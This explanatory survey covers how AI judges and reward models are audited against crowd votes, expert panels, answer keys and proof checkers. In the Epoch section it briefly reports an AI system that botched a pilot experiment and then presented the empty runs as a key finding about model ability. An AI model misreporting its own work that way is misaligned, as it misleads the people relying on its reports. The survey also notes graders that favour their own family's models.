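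The same study also compared reward models on an outcome that was not based on crowd votes. Malik and colleagues had each model choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven benchmarks, most of which have checkable answers. Among the 14 ordinary reward models, the quality of the chosen responses had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on crowd votes and 0.85 with accuracy on correctness. Accuracy on crowd votes was as good a guide to the quality of the chosen responses as accuracy on correctness, even though quality here mostly meant correctness.

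Neither the correctness score nor the crowd-vote score was a good guide to how well a reward model would work in training. Three reward models built from a different language model than the one being trained had the three highest correctness scores and ranked near the top on crowd votes, but the models trained with them averaged between 54.5 and 56.4 on a set of benchmarks. The other 11 ordinary reward models came from the same family as the model being trained, and the models trained with them averaged between 57.0 and 60.7.

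### Length, formatting and confidence

A common objection to crowd votes is that they reward presentation. In Huang and colleagues' first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. But length is a poor sign of correctness. When Frick and colleagues tested a simple baseline that favours the longer response, it picked the right one in 46% of pairs with one right and one wrong response, slightly worse than chance.

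The 72% overstates the effect of length, because the better chatbots also tended to write longer answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works like Chatbot Arena. It estimated the effect of each feature after controlling for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. An increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 17% for variety of vocabulary, 11% for bold text and 8% for length. For two evenly matched models, the bold text effect means winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%, and the length effect means winning about 52%.

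Small effects can still reorder a leaderboard when many models have similar scores, and one model may use far more bold text than another in almost every answer. The effects also vary between crowds and occasions. After Huang and colleagues controlled for formatting and the models' overall strength, the effect of length was too small to distinguish from chance in their first round. It was clear in the second, where a difference of one standard deviation would have moved an even match to about 60%. In the French votes, the effect of bold text was 16% in single-question conversations and 3% in longer ones. People may pay less attention to formatting as a conversation continues, or those who have longer conversations may differ from other voters to begin with.

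These studies didn't measure whether voters reward confidence, but it's plausible that they do, given that Chiang and colleagues' voters often missed factual errors. A voter who doesn't notice that an answer is wrong has no reason to mark it down for sounding confident.

### Controlling for style

Statisticians can adjust for the features that a program can count. Style control adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model so that the predicted result depends on the differences in style between the two answers as well as the gap between the two models' scores. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) measures the difference in length as (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), so a 300-word answer against a 100-word one counts as 0.5. The software estimates the feature weights and the models' scores together. The resulting scores are meant to show what voters would prefer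 if every answer had the same style.

The adjustment can change the result. In Huang and colleagues' first round, voters' ratings gave a reference chatbot trained by Nvidia a score of 1,182 and the best agent-trained chatbot 1,161. After the adjustment, the scores were 1,094 and 1,095. In the French data, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more.

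Style control may remove some real quality along with the bias, because a longer answer may be more complete and a list may make instructions easier to follow. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this by comparing their rankings with seven capability benchmarks. If style had been hiding the models' true ability, the adjusted ranking should have matched the benchmarks better. The full adjustment lowered the correlation with six of the seven, including a fall from 0.72 to 0.64 for the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A lighter adjustment for formatting alone lowered all seven correlations, though none of those changes was clearly more than chance. They conclude that only an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed could separate bias from quality.

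Style and content were hard to separate in Huang and colleagues' second round, which gave each AI agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. One agent lengthened its chatbot's median answer from 61 tokens (short pieces of text) to 508, and the chatbot's gap to the Nvidia model shrank from 207 points to 35 even with style control. A fifth of its earlier answers had been under 150 characters, so the extra length probably added useful content. Another chatbot gained 98 points with answers about as long as before. Across the ten chatbots, changes in voters' ratings had no clear relation to changes in benchmark scores.

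Style control also does less for an audit of a judge than for a leaderboard. It corrects the models' scores but not the individual votes, so an auditor who measures agreement vote by vote is still using uncorrected data. Norman and colleagues found that answer length had almost no correlation with their judges' verdicts on MT-Bench, at most about 0.01. If voters favour length for its own sake, such judges will agree with them less often because they don't share the bias. An auditor can check for the effects of length bias by reporting agreement separately for pairs in which the voter chose the longer answer and pairs in which the voter chose the shorter one. A judge that agrees with voters only because it also favours length will do well on the first group and badly on the second.

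## Expert panels as the reference

Crowd voters often miss factual errors, so people who audit AI judges in medicine, law or finance usually ask experts for the reference verdicts. But experts are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with one another. A panel can be much more accurate than any one of its members or no better at all, depending on whether the members make the same mistakes.

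### How a panel produces a label

The organiser of an expert panel first decides who counts as an expert. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years of experience, averaged 14, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Other members of the same occupations graded the results. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience and let them skip tasks outside their field, since someone who negotiates mergers may know little about choosing a jury.

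Many panels give their experts a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance. The rubrics in Yang and colleagues' study came from BigLaw Bench, a set of legal tasks owned by the AI company Harvey. Responses gain points for substance, structure and style, and lose points for invented facts or irrelevant material. A rubric can also ask for a single yes or no, such as whether a response tells the patient to seek emergency care. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, notes that finer scales lower agreement between graders. Other panels have no rubric and simply ask experts which of two outputs is better.

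The experts should rate alone, without seeing who or what produced each output. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but didn't change the style, which can identify the model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

When two experts disagree, the panel can discuss the item, bring in a third expert or take a vote. Bringing in a third expert only for disagreements gives the same verdicts as a vote among three, because two experts who agree already form a majority. It does not favour the judge as discrepant resolution does, because the judge's verdicts play no part in choosing which items the third expert sees. Discussion can correct an oversight, but a confident or senior member may talk the others into a mistake. The panel should therefore record each member's verdict before any discussion.

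Finally, a rule combines the ratings into one label. A majority vote usually settles pass/fail verdicts, and scores are usually averaged, while the Bradley-Terry model can turn pairwise choices into a ranking. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of AI models on legal work, had three legal experts grade each response in a sample, then chose as its judge Gemini 3 Pro, the candidate whose scores correlated best with the experts'. Luck probably explains part of the top candidate's lead on a single sample, so an auditor should measure its agreement with experts again on new items.

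### What a majority of three adds

Suppose that three experts each give the right pass/fail verdict 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, which has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512, or if exactly two are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. Together that makes 0.896, so the panel has about half the error rate of one expert. For experts with accuracy p, the formula is:

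P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

However, if the three experts always make their mistakes on the same items, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as each expert alone. Paying for the second and third experts therefore does not improve accuracy.

Experts on most panels probably share some of their errors but not all of them. If every expert gets the same 10% of items wrong, and each also errs at random on one in nine of the others, then each expert is right 80% of the time, but no panel can be right more than 90% of the time, however large it is.

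| Mistakes | One expert | Majority of three | Majority of five | How often two experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 80% | 90% | 94% | 68% |
| Half shared | 80% | 87% | 89% | 82% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The last column shows that a vote adds least in the panel whose members agree most often, which makes high agreement ambiguous. Similarly, Yang and colleagues write that raters who agree may be responding to the same surface features rather than to quality.

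A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single expert. If each expert has only a 40% chance of getting an item right, a majority of three has a 35% chance. Voting strengthens whichever answer is more common among experts, even if that answer is a misconception.

### Physicians and HealthBench

In 2025 Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well chatbots answer health questions. A judge model marks whether each response meets criteria such as asking for missing information. To check this judge, the researchers collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a response and one criterion.

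Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that GPT-4.1, the judge in the 2025 check, reached a macro F1 of 0.709. An F1 score combines two figures. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that match the physicians', and recall is the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. With P for precision and R for recall:

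F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a judge can't do well by ignoring the rarer verdict. Because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, a program that always answered "met" would score 0.87 on that verdict and zero on the other, for a macro F1 of about 0.44. Physicians' macro F1 against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation, so GPT-4.1 did about as well as a physician.

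Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. To find out why, Borgohain and Mariathas split up the variance in the "met" and "not met" verdicts. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance, the criterion explained 15.8%, and the individual case accounted for the other 81.8%.

The 81.8% figure is a share of the variance in verdicts, not of the disagreement among physicians, so it also includes real differences between responses, some of which meet a criterion while others don't. By a rough calculation from the published figures, physicians' disagreement over the same case is still the largest part, at about 60% of all the variance in verdicts. Real differences between responses judged on the same criterion account for about 23%.

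The 2.4% means that physicians differed little in how strict they were overall, so replacing the strictest and most lenient panel members would hardly reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties had clearly different disagreement rates either.

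The best clue came from labels that a separate group of physicians had agreed on for some of the conversations. They recorded whether a conversation contained uncertainty that more information could have removed, such as missing context or an ambiguous question, or only true medical uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| True medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
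| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while true medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Insufficient context, which the physicians labelled separately, multiplied the odds by 1.56. This may be because physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can agree that a good response should say so, but each may assume something different when the patient's age or medication is missing.

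An organiser can therefore reduce disagreement by writing more complete questions, but probably not by much, because the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried other factors, including the wording of the criteria and the length of the responses, but none explained much more.

Some of the remaining disagreements could be random slips, but no physician rated the same case twice, so the data can't separate slips from settled differences of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an experiment by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists looked twice at the same breast biopsies. On samples with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Larger panels would remove disagreements caused by slips of this kind, but would only give a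 more precise measure of how physicians split when their opinions are settled. Most of the disagreements in HealthBench have no majority opinion, because exactly two physicians rated 94.1% of all cases.

### Blind comparisons by professionals

GDPval tests models on whole pieces of professional work, such as a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 tasks, experts saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled submissions, usually without knowing which came from a person. They ranked the submissions and explained their choices, taking over an hour per comparison on average. For the main results, three experts graded each of a model's three attempts at a task.

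Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. The agreement between two raters is one minus the difference between their scores, so a tie against a win counts as half agreement. On this measure, agreement between experts averaged 70.8%, and agreement between experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5 averaged 65.7%. The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a program that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

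Agreement also depends on how good the models are. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a program that always picked the human's work would have contradicted them only that often. For GPT-5, it would have contradicted them 39% of the time. Experts and the automated grader both agreed less as the models got better. Agreement figures from 2025 may therefore be too high for current models' outputs, even if the graders are just as careful.

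The automated grader agreed with the experts less when judging capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. Such a grader could be close to expert level on average and still be a poor choice for comparing its maker's models with a competitor's.

They also asked other experts to review a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these second ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's work to the human's. The second experts seem to have known that a colleague had preferred the human's work, because the option for preferring GPT-5's was worded as a disagreement with the first grader. That may have discouraged some of them from choosing it. The 23% can't be used to correct GPT-5's score, because nobody re-checked the comparisons it had won.

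### Rubric scores and choices between pairs

JudgmentBench tests whether lawyers judge quality better with a rubric or by choosing between two outputs. To avoid defining quality by either method, Yang and colleagues created the differences in quality themselves by instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal work at an excellent, good or intermediate level. For each level, the instructions set six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness, to that same level.

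The 51 lawyers used both methods, alternating from task to task, so nobody scored and compared the outputs for the same task. Comparing pairs was both faster and better at recovering the intended order:

| | Choice between pairs | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher level preferred or scored higher | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

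The first row has a chance level of 50%, and ties between rubric scores count as half. The first two rows show how much pooling can help. A single lawyer picked the higher level only two times in three, but the study collected about 17 choices for each pair of levels in each task. If 17 people are each right 66.9% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 93% of the time. Pooling did much less for the rubric scores, which were barely better than chance to begin with. The two outputs got the same score on an individual criterion in about three quarters of comparisons.

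The better outputs were usually longer, so the lawyers could have recovered the order partly by favouring length. Yang and colleagues tested this with 300 further comparisons in which they reversed which output was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better outputs was associated with length. Removing that share would lower the 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%. This comparison is rough because nobody adjusted the rubric scores for length, and a longer legal analysis may be better because it covers more.

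*SoK* raises two other objections. First, the instructions made all six qualities better or worse together, whereas real legal answers differ in which issues they address, and rubrics are good at recording those differences. Second, nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. The result is therefore stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general. A rubric also shows an auditor why an output lost, which a choice between two outputs does not.

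All eight AI graders that Yang and colleagues tried also picked out the better outputs more often by comparing pairs than by using the rubric. GPT-5.4's rankings were closer to the lawyers' when it compared pairs, though the correlation was still only 0.375, against 0.200 with the rubric. When GPT-5.4 used the rubric, it gave better outputs more points but also deducted more, and the two roughly cancelled out. Ignoring the deductions made its rankings much better but had little effect on the lawyers'. A judge and a panel can therefore use the same rubric quite differently, and an auditor who compares only total scores would miss that difference.

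### Epoch AI's employee standard

The research group Epoch AI grades models on its own work, including research planning, data analysis and graphic design. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The graders use the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

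The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a 65% score is still a failed task, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented this as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader who checked only whether the report had a clear finding might have given it credit.

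*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a later round with six models. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, so leading a general index of ability doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept. The tasks all come from one organisation, and other employers might reach different verdicts.

### Is agreement between experts a ceiling or a pass mark?

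Researchers often report that a judge agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. Some treat this level of agreement as the most that could be expected of any judge, while others take reaching it to show that a judge is good enough to use.

Borgohain and Mariathas take the first view of HealthBench. They call physician disagreement "a structural ceiling on performance" and attribute much of GPT-4.1's shortfall in F1 to it. Disagreement does limit how well any judge can match individual physicians, but the limit is usually higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other, as with the crowd votes on MT-Bench. Physicians agreed on about 78% of HealthBench cases, so the best possible judge would match an individual physician between 78% and 87% of the time. Experts on GDPval agreed 71% of the time, which gives a range of 71% to 82%.

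In medicine, AI judges have already passed the supposed ceiling set by agreement between human experts. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in which a jury of several models agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with one another (reliability coefficients of 0.47 and 0.43). They think the models were probably more consistent rather than better at judging. That is plausible, and it would mean that a judge can exceed human agreement without knowing more than the humans do.

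Expert agreement limits a judge's accuracy even less, because a judge can be right where most experts are wrong. The audit will still count those verdicts as mistakes.

The case for using agreement between experts as a pass mark is better. If a company would otherwise hire one expert to grade its outputs, and a judge matches other experts as often as that expert would, it looks like a fair replacement. But the pass mark is too easy when experts disagree a lot. In field trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5, diagnoses of major depression had a kappa of only 0.28. A judge that did no better would pass, but few people would want to rely on it. In the extreme case where experts split evenly on every item, a coin flip agrees with them as often as they agree with each other.

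Two graders with the same agreement rate can also do very different amounts of damage. Suppose that models A and B are equally good and that each deserves to win 500 of 1,000 comparisons. An expert who makes random mistakes on 20% of them will still give each model about 500 wins. A judge that also makes 200 mistakes, all in favour of A, will give A 700 wins and B 300. If other experts also make random mistakes on 20% of comparisons, both graders will agree with them about 68% of the time. The judge would therefore match the expert on agreement while wrongly ranking A well above B. A judge with a mild preference for its own family of models would distort the ranking in the same way, but by less. If it were used in training, it would apply that bias to every output it scored.

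The comparison must also use the same reference for the judge and the experts. In the example of experts who are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, two experts agree 68% of the time. A judge of the same quality also agrees with one expert 68% of the time, but it agrees with the majority of three experts 74% of the time, because the majority is more accurate. A paper that compares the 74% with the 68% makes the judge look better than an expert when the two are equal.

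Agreement between experts is therefore a baseline, not a ceiling or a pass mark. It shows roughly whether a judge could replace one expert on the panel without noticeably changing the agreement rate. It doesn't show that the judge could replace the whole panel, or that either the judge or the panel is right.

An auditor can use this baseline fairly by leaving out each expert in turn and comparing both that expert and the judge with the majority of the others. Yang and colleagues did this for the experts only. Their lawyers matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, although they had usually seen different versions of the outputs. The auditor should also report unanimous and split items separately. A judge that contradicts a unanimous panel has probably made a mistake, or noticed one that all the experts made. A split item may have no single correct verdict, and a method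 that keeps the disagreement may suit it better than a vote. Leaving one expert out requires at least four per item, so that the remaining experts can form a majority without ties. GDPval had three for most results, and HealthBench usually had two.

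## Answer keys and proof checkers as the reference

An auditor can label a response right or wrong by comparing its final answer with an answer key. This avoids much of the disagreement found on expert panels. But people write the keys and sometimes get them wrong, and a person or program still has to decide whether a response matches.

### How JudgeBench turns a key into an audit

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) turned test questions with answer keys into pairs of responses for judges to compare. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked each response against the key. The researchers dropped the questions on which GPT-4o's responses were all right or all wrong. For each remaining question, they paired a right response with a wrong one.

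One question asks for the capacity of a noisy communication channel, given its output power. One response wrongly uses this as the input signal's power and gets 0.7925 bits. The other subtracts the noise power first and gets the correct answer, 0.5 bits. Both responses are short and fluent, so a judge has to find the mistake to pick the correct one.

The benchmark has 350 pairs. The table gives early scores for two judges that wrote their own answer before comparing the responses.

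| Category | Source of questions | Pairs | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | College-level exams | 154 | 50.7% | 67.5% |
| Reasoning | Logic puzzles and similar tasks | 98 | 54.1% | 89.8% |
| Mathematics | Competitions | 56 | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Coding | Programming contests | 42 | 59.5% | 100% |
| All | | 350 | 56.6% | 80.9% |

Both responses in a pair come from the same model, as in the correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations. A judge therefore can't rely on differences in style, favour its own model's response or benefit from a weaker model's more obvious mistakes.

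The test is unusually hard for the source model, GPT-4o, because it uses questions that GPT-4o gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. The other four judges they tried, including GPT-4o, lost between 1 and 7 points. An auditor who builds a test this way should therefore choose a source model that is not one of the judges being compared.

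### Asking twice with the order swapped

Because some judges favour one position, Tan and colleagues showed each pair to the judge twice, reversing the order the second time. A judge gets credit if it picks the right response both times, or picks it once and calls a tie once. It gets no credit if it picks a different response each time or calls a tie both times.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of responses, each in both orders. It picks the right response both times on 60 pairs, picks the wrong one both times on 18, and changes its choice with the order on the other 22. If a pair counts as correct only when the judge is right both times, the judge scores 60%. If the auditor instead averages its accuracy over the two rounds, it scores 71%, because it was right once on each of the 22 pairs.

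The rule also changes the score expected from guessing. A judge that guesses afresh in each order is right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and a judge that always picks the first response scores zero. Tan and colleagues compare their scores with 50%, the expected score of a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps that answer in both orders. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, which they describe as no better than random guessing. It probably did somewhat better than that, since some of its failures must have been pairs on which it contradicted itself.

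Small judges still contradict themselves often. Nandakishore (2026) found in *CLM-as-a-Judge* that Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 22% of items when the order of the responses changed. A reward model of similar size did so on 0.2%, because it scores each response separately. CLM, the judge Nandakishore set out to test, changed its verdict on 0.02% of items but scored only 47.5% on JudgeBench, about the same as guessing.

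### Where recent judges stand

Judges have improved greatly since those first results. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reports JudgeBench scores of 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with reasoning on. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4%. These scores average the judge's stated probabilities over both orders of the answers, so a judge that contradicts itself can still get credit if it was more confident when it was right. This slightly inflates the scores relative to the early ones, but it can't account for a rise from 57% to 95%.

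At this level of accuracy, mistakes in the answer key start to matter. Opus 5.5 disagreed with the labels on about 19 of the 350 pairs. If the labels were wrong on 3% of pairs and Opus was right about those, more than half of its apparent mistakes would be correct verdicts. JudgeBench may also contain unusually many ambiguous questions, because it filters out questions on which a model gets the same result every time, and a model that can read a question in two ways will probably answer it differently on different attempts.

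### Deciding whether a response matches the key

The program that marked JudgeBench's knowledge questions searched each response for text in a set format, so it sometimes marked a correct response wrong because of a small formatting difference. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini also check each response, regardless of format, and discarded those on which the two disagreed. Otherwise, some pairs would have contained two correct responses, and a judge could have matched the label by picking the better-formatted one.

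*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this matching step on its own. Some programs look for a phrase such as "The answer is" and compare the words after it with the key, which fails when a response states its answer differently. A language model can handle any wording but may misjudge whether two answers are the same.

The correct verdict can also depend on the question. A formula equal to the one in the key normally counts as correct, but if the question said to simplify an expression, an unsimplified version should fail. If a question has several valid answers and the key lists them all, a response only needs to give one of them.

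To test how well models handle such cases, Liu and colleagues collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. They removed the ones that several models had easily agreed on and had people label the disputed ones. GPT-4.1 judged 81.1% of the resulting test items correctly, but only 66.6% of the mathematics items. CompassVerifier, which the researchers trained specifically for matching, reached 90.8% overall and 84.1% on mathematics.

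Both models would make fewer mistakes on ordinary responses, because the test leaves out the easy ones. CompassVerifier also had an advantage, since much of its training data came from the same process as the test. Its lead was smaller on the hard part of another team's test, where it scored 89.7% and the best general model that Liu and colleagues tried scored 81.8%.

An auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by asking for answers that are easy to compare. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Many of the answers were formulas, which physicists can write in different notations. The researchers decided that having a model compare the formulas would add a source of error, so they added values for the quantities in each problem and asked for a number. For example, a question about how fast hypothetical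 particles called axions turn into light became a request for the rate at two particular masses.

Even this left some ambiguity. After the final runs, the researchers found that two problems didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they had to accept more than one answer.

### Judges with and without a reference answer

An answer key can help the judge as well as the auditor. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference a key makes to the judge. Finance professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with full worked answers, and spent about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts.

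Six models answered these questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which gave 1,200 responses. Three people labelled each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and the finance professionals labelled the 960 responses to their own questions. Labellers had to mark a whole response incorrect if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear majority for "correct" or "incorrect", so their results apply to the clearer cases.

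Five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, when it had to pick the correct response from a pair.

| GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o was a poor judge of answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, and it did worse when given its own wrong answer as a reference. With a correct reference, it judged these answers almost as well as answers to questions it could answer. The other four judges showed the same pattern.

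JudgeBench gives similar evidence that a model's ability to judge answers depends on its ability to solve the questions. When Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the questions directly, it got 54.6% right, close to its 56.6% as a judge. However, GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at doing it, while the reverse was true for code.

A reference helps a judge mainly by being correct. Krumdick and colleagues gave judges different references for questions that GPT-4o could answer, and compared the judges' verdicts with human labels. Average kappa was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had confirmed, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong reference. People can therefore save time by having a model write the references, but they need to check them. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 had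 a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

A stronger model's answer can help a weaker judge even when nobody has checked it. Subramanian tested 14 "decision models", fast judges that return probabilities without writing text, on JudgeBench. When they were given one GPT-5.6 answer per question, eleven scored between 90% and 93%. One of the weaker ones rose from 70.0% to 91.4%. This works only where the stronger model is usually right.

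If the auditor labels the responses with the same reference that the judge receives, the labels and the judge's verdicts will tend to share the reference's mistakes. The people who labelled responses for BFF-Bench saw the same written answers as the judges in the last column of the table, so part of that high agreement could come from shared mistakes. A large effect is unlikely because the finance professionals had checked those answers carefully. An auditor can limit the risk by having someone solve a sample of the questions without seeing the key.

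### When the key is wrong

Even careful experts often write wrong answer keys. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* is a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, it released a second version in June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Those 147 problems are 42% of the total of 350 given in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026).

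*HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed and revised Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert-level questions. Some answer keys were wrong, while others used the wrong units or contradicted the accompanying explanation. Some questions were ambiguous or relied on unstated assumptions. After the revision, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items that had been faulty.

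A benchmark can also accidentally collect wrong answer keys if its makers keep only the questions that current models fail. A model can match a wrong key only by making the same mistake or guessing, so the makers will keep questions with wrong keys along with the hard ones. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that agents could solve because they wanted a representative set.

Models can help find wrong keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice question where at most one model's answer matched the key, and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. Checking only these questions saves a lot of work, but it misses any wrong key that several models agree with.

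In a larger review reported in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined apparent mistakes by GPT-5.6 Sol on six tests and decided whether the model, the grader, or the question and its key was at fault. On three tests drawn from public sources, the model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key gave √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading program compared how the formulas were written and gave no credit.

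On these three tests and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so the 4 in 152 does not mean that the tests were almost entirely wrong. Like discrepant resolution in medicine, such a review is biased in the model's favour.

The effect is easiest to see on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after corrections cut the set from 202 questions to 116. Based on the published percentages, the model had about 96 correct answers before the corrections and about 91 after. The score rose because the model had failed most of the removed questions. Removing a faulty question is reasonable, but nobody looked for equally faulty questions among those the model had passed.

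CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, gives better evidence because the researchers did not limit their review to problems the model got wrong. They repaired 29 problems and removed one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader.

In *TheoPhysEval*, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, but the researchers at first thought it had failed several more. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' original solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's answers.

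The researchers say they re-checked only the answers that Astra seemed to have got wrong, which could have inflated its score. The risk is much smaller here than with pass/fail verdicts, where two people can easily both pass a bad answer, because two separate calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong number to several digits. The main exception would be a mistake with a common cause. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so their solutions could contain the same errors as Astra's.

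### Right answers from bad reasoning

An answer key covers only the final answer, so a response with wrong reasoning can pass. Guessing is the simplest case. Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions and guesses on the rest. With four options per question, it will guess about 7 or 8 correctly, so roughly one in ten of its correct answers is a lucky guess. With ten options, the figure is about one in 25. Chandra and colleagues made guessing nearly impossible by asking for specific numbers, but two errors in a calculation can still cancel out.

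An answer key is a suitable reference if users need only the number. If they will rely on the explanation, or if the judge's scores will train another model, a reference that accepts bad reasoning is a problem. An auditor using the key might mark a judge wrong for correctly rejecting a response that reached the right number through bad reasoning.

Judges can also be right for the wrong reason. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether judges detect claims that an answer's sources don't support. Its reviewers had a separate category for cases where the judge correctly flagged an answer but gave a poor explanation or pointed to the wrong place. These verdicts count as successes in an agreement rate, even though the judge may miss the same error when nothing else in the answer looks suspicious.

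In mathematics, graders can check the reasoning by reading the whole proof. A grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) allows full marks only if every step is correct and justified, nothing is missing and the final answer is right. To audit a judge that grades this way, researchers usually need human grades as the reference.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared AI judges with human graders on 200 items. Most of the cheap judges did about as well as the leading models at deciding whether a proof should pass, but the leading models followed the human scores more closely, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.72 against 0.62 to 0.68. Using human scores as the reference brings back the weaknesses of an expert panel, because a human grader can miss a gap in a long proof, and a judge may miss the same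 gap.

### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker is a program that verifies proofs. Lean, the best-known example in AI research, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. The author writes the statement precisely, then a proof in which each step applies a rule of logic, a definition or an earlier result. A small core program checks every step. If it accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's basic assumptions and any the proof adds, however long the proof is and whoever or whatever wrote it. Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses, and the auditor has to confirm that none were added.

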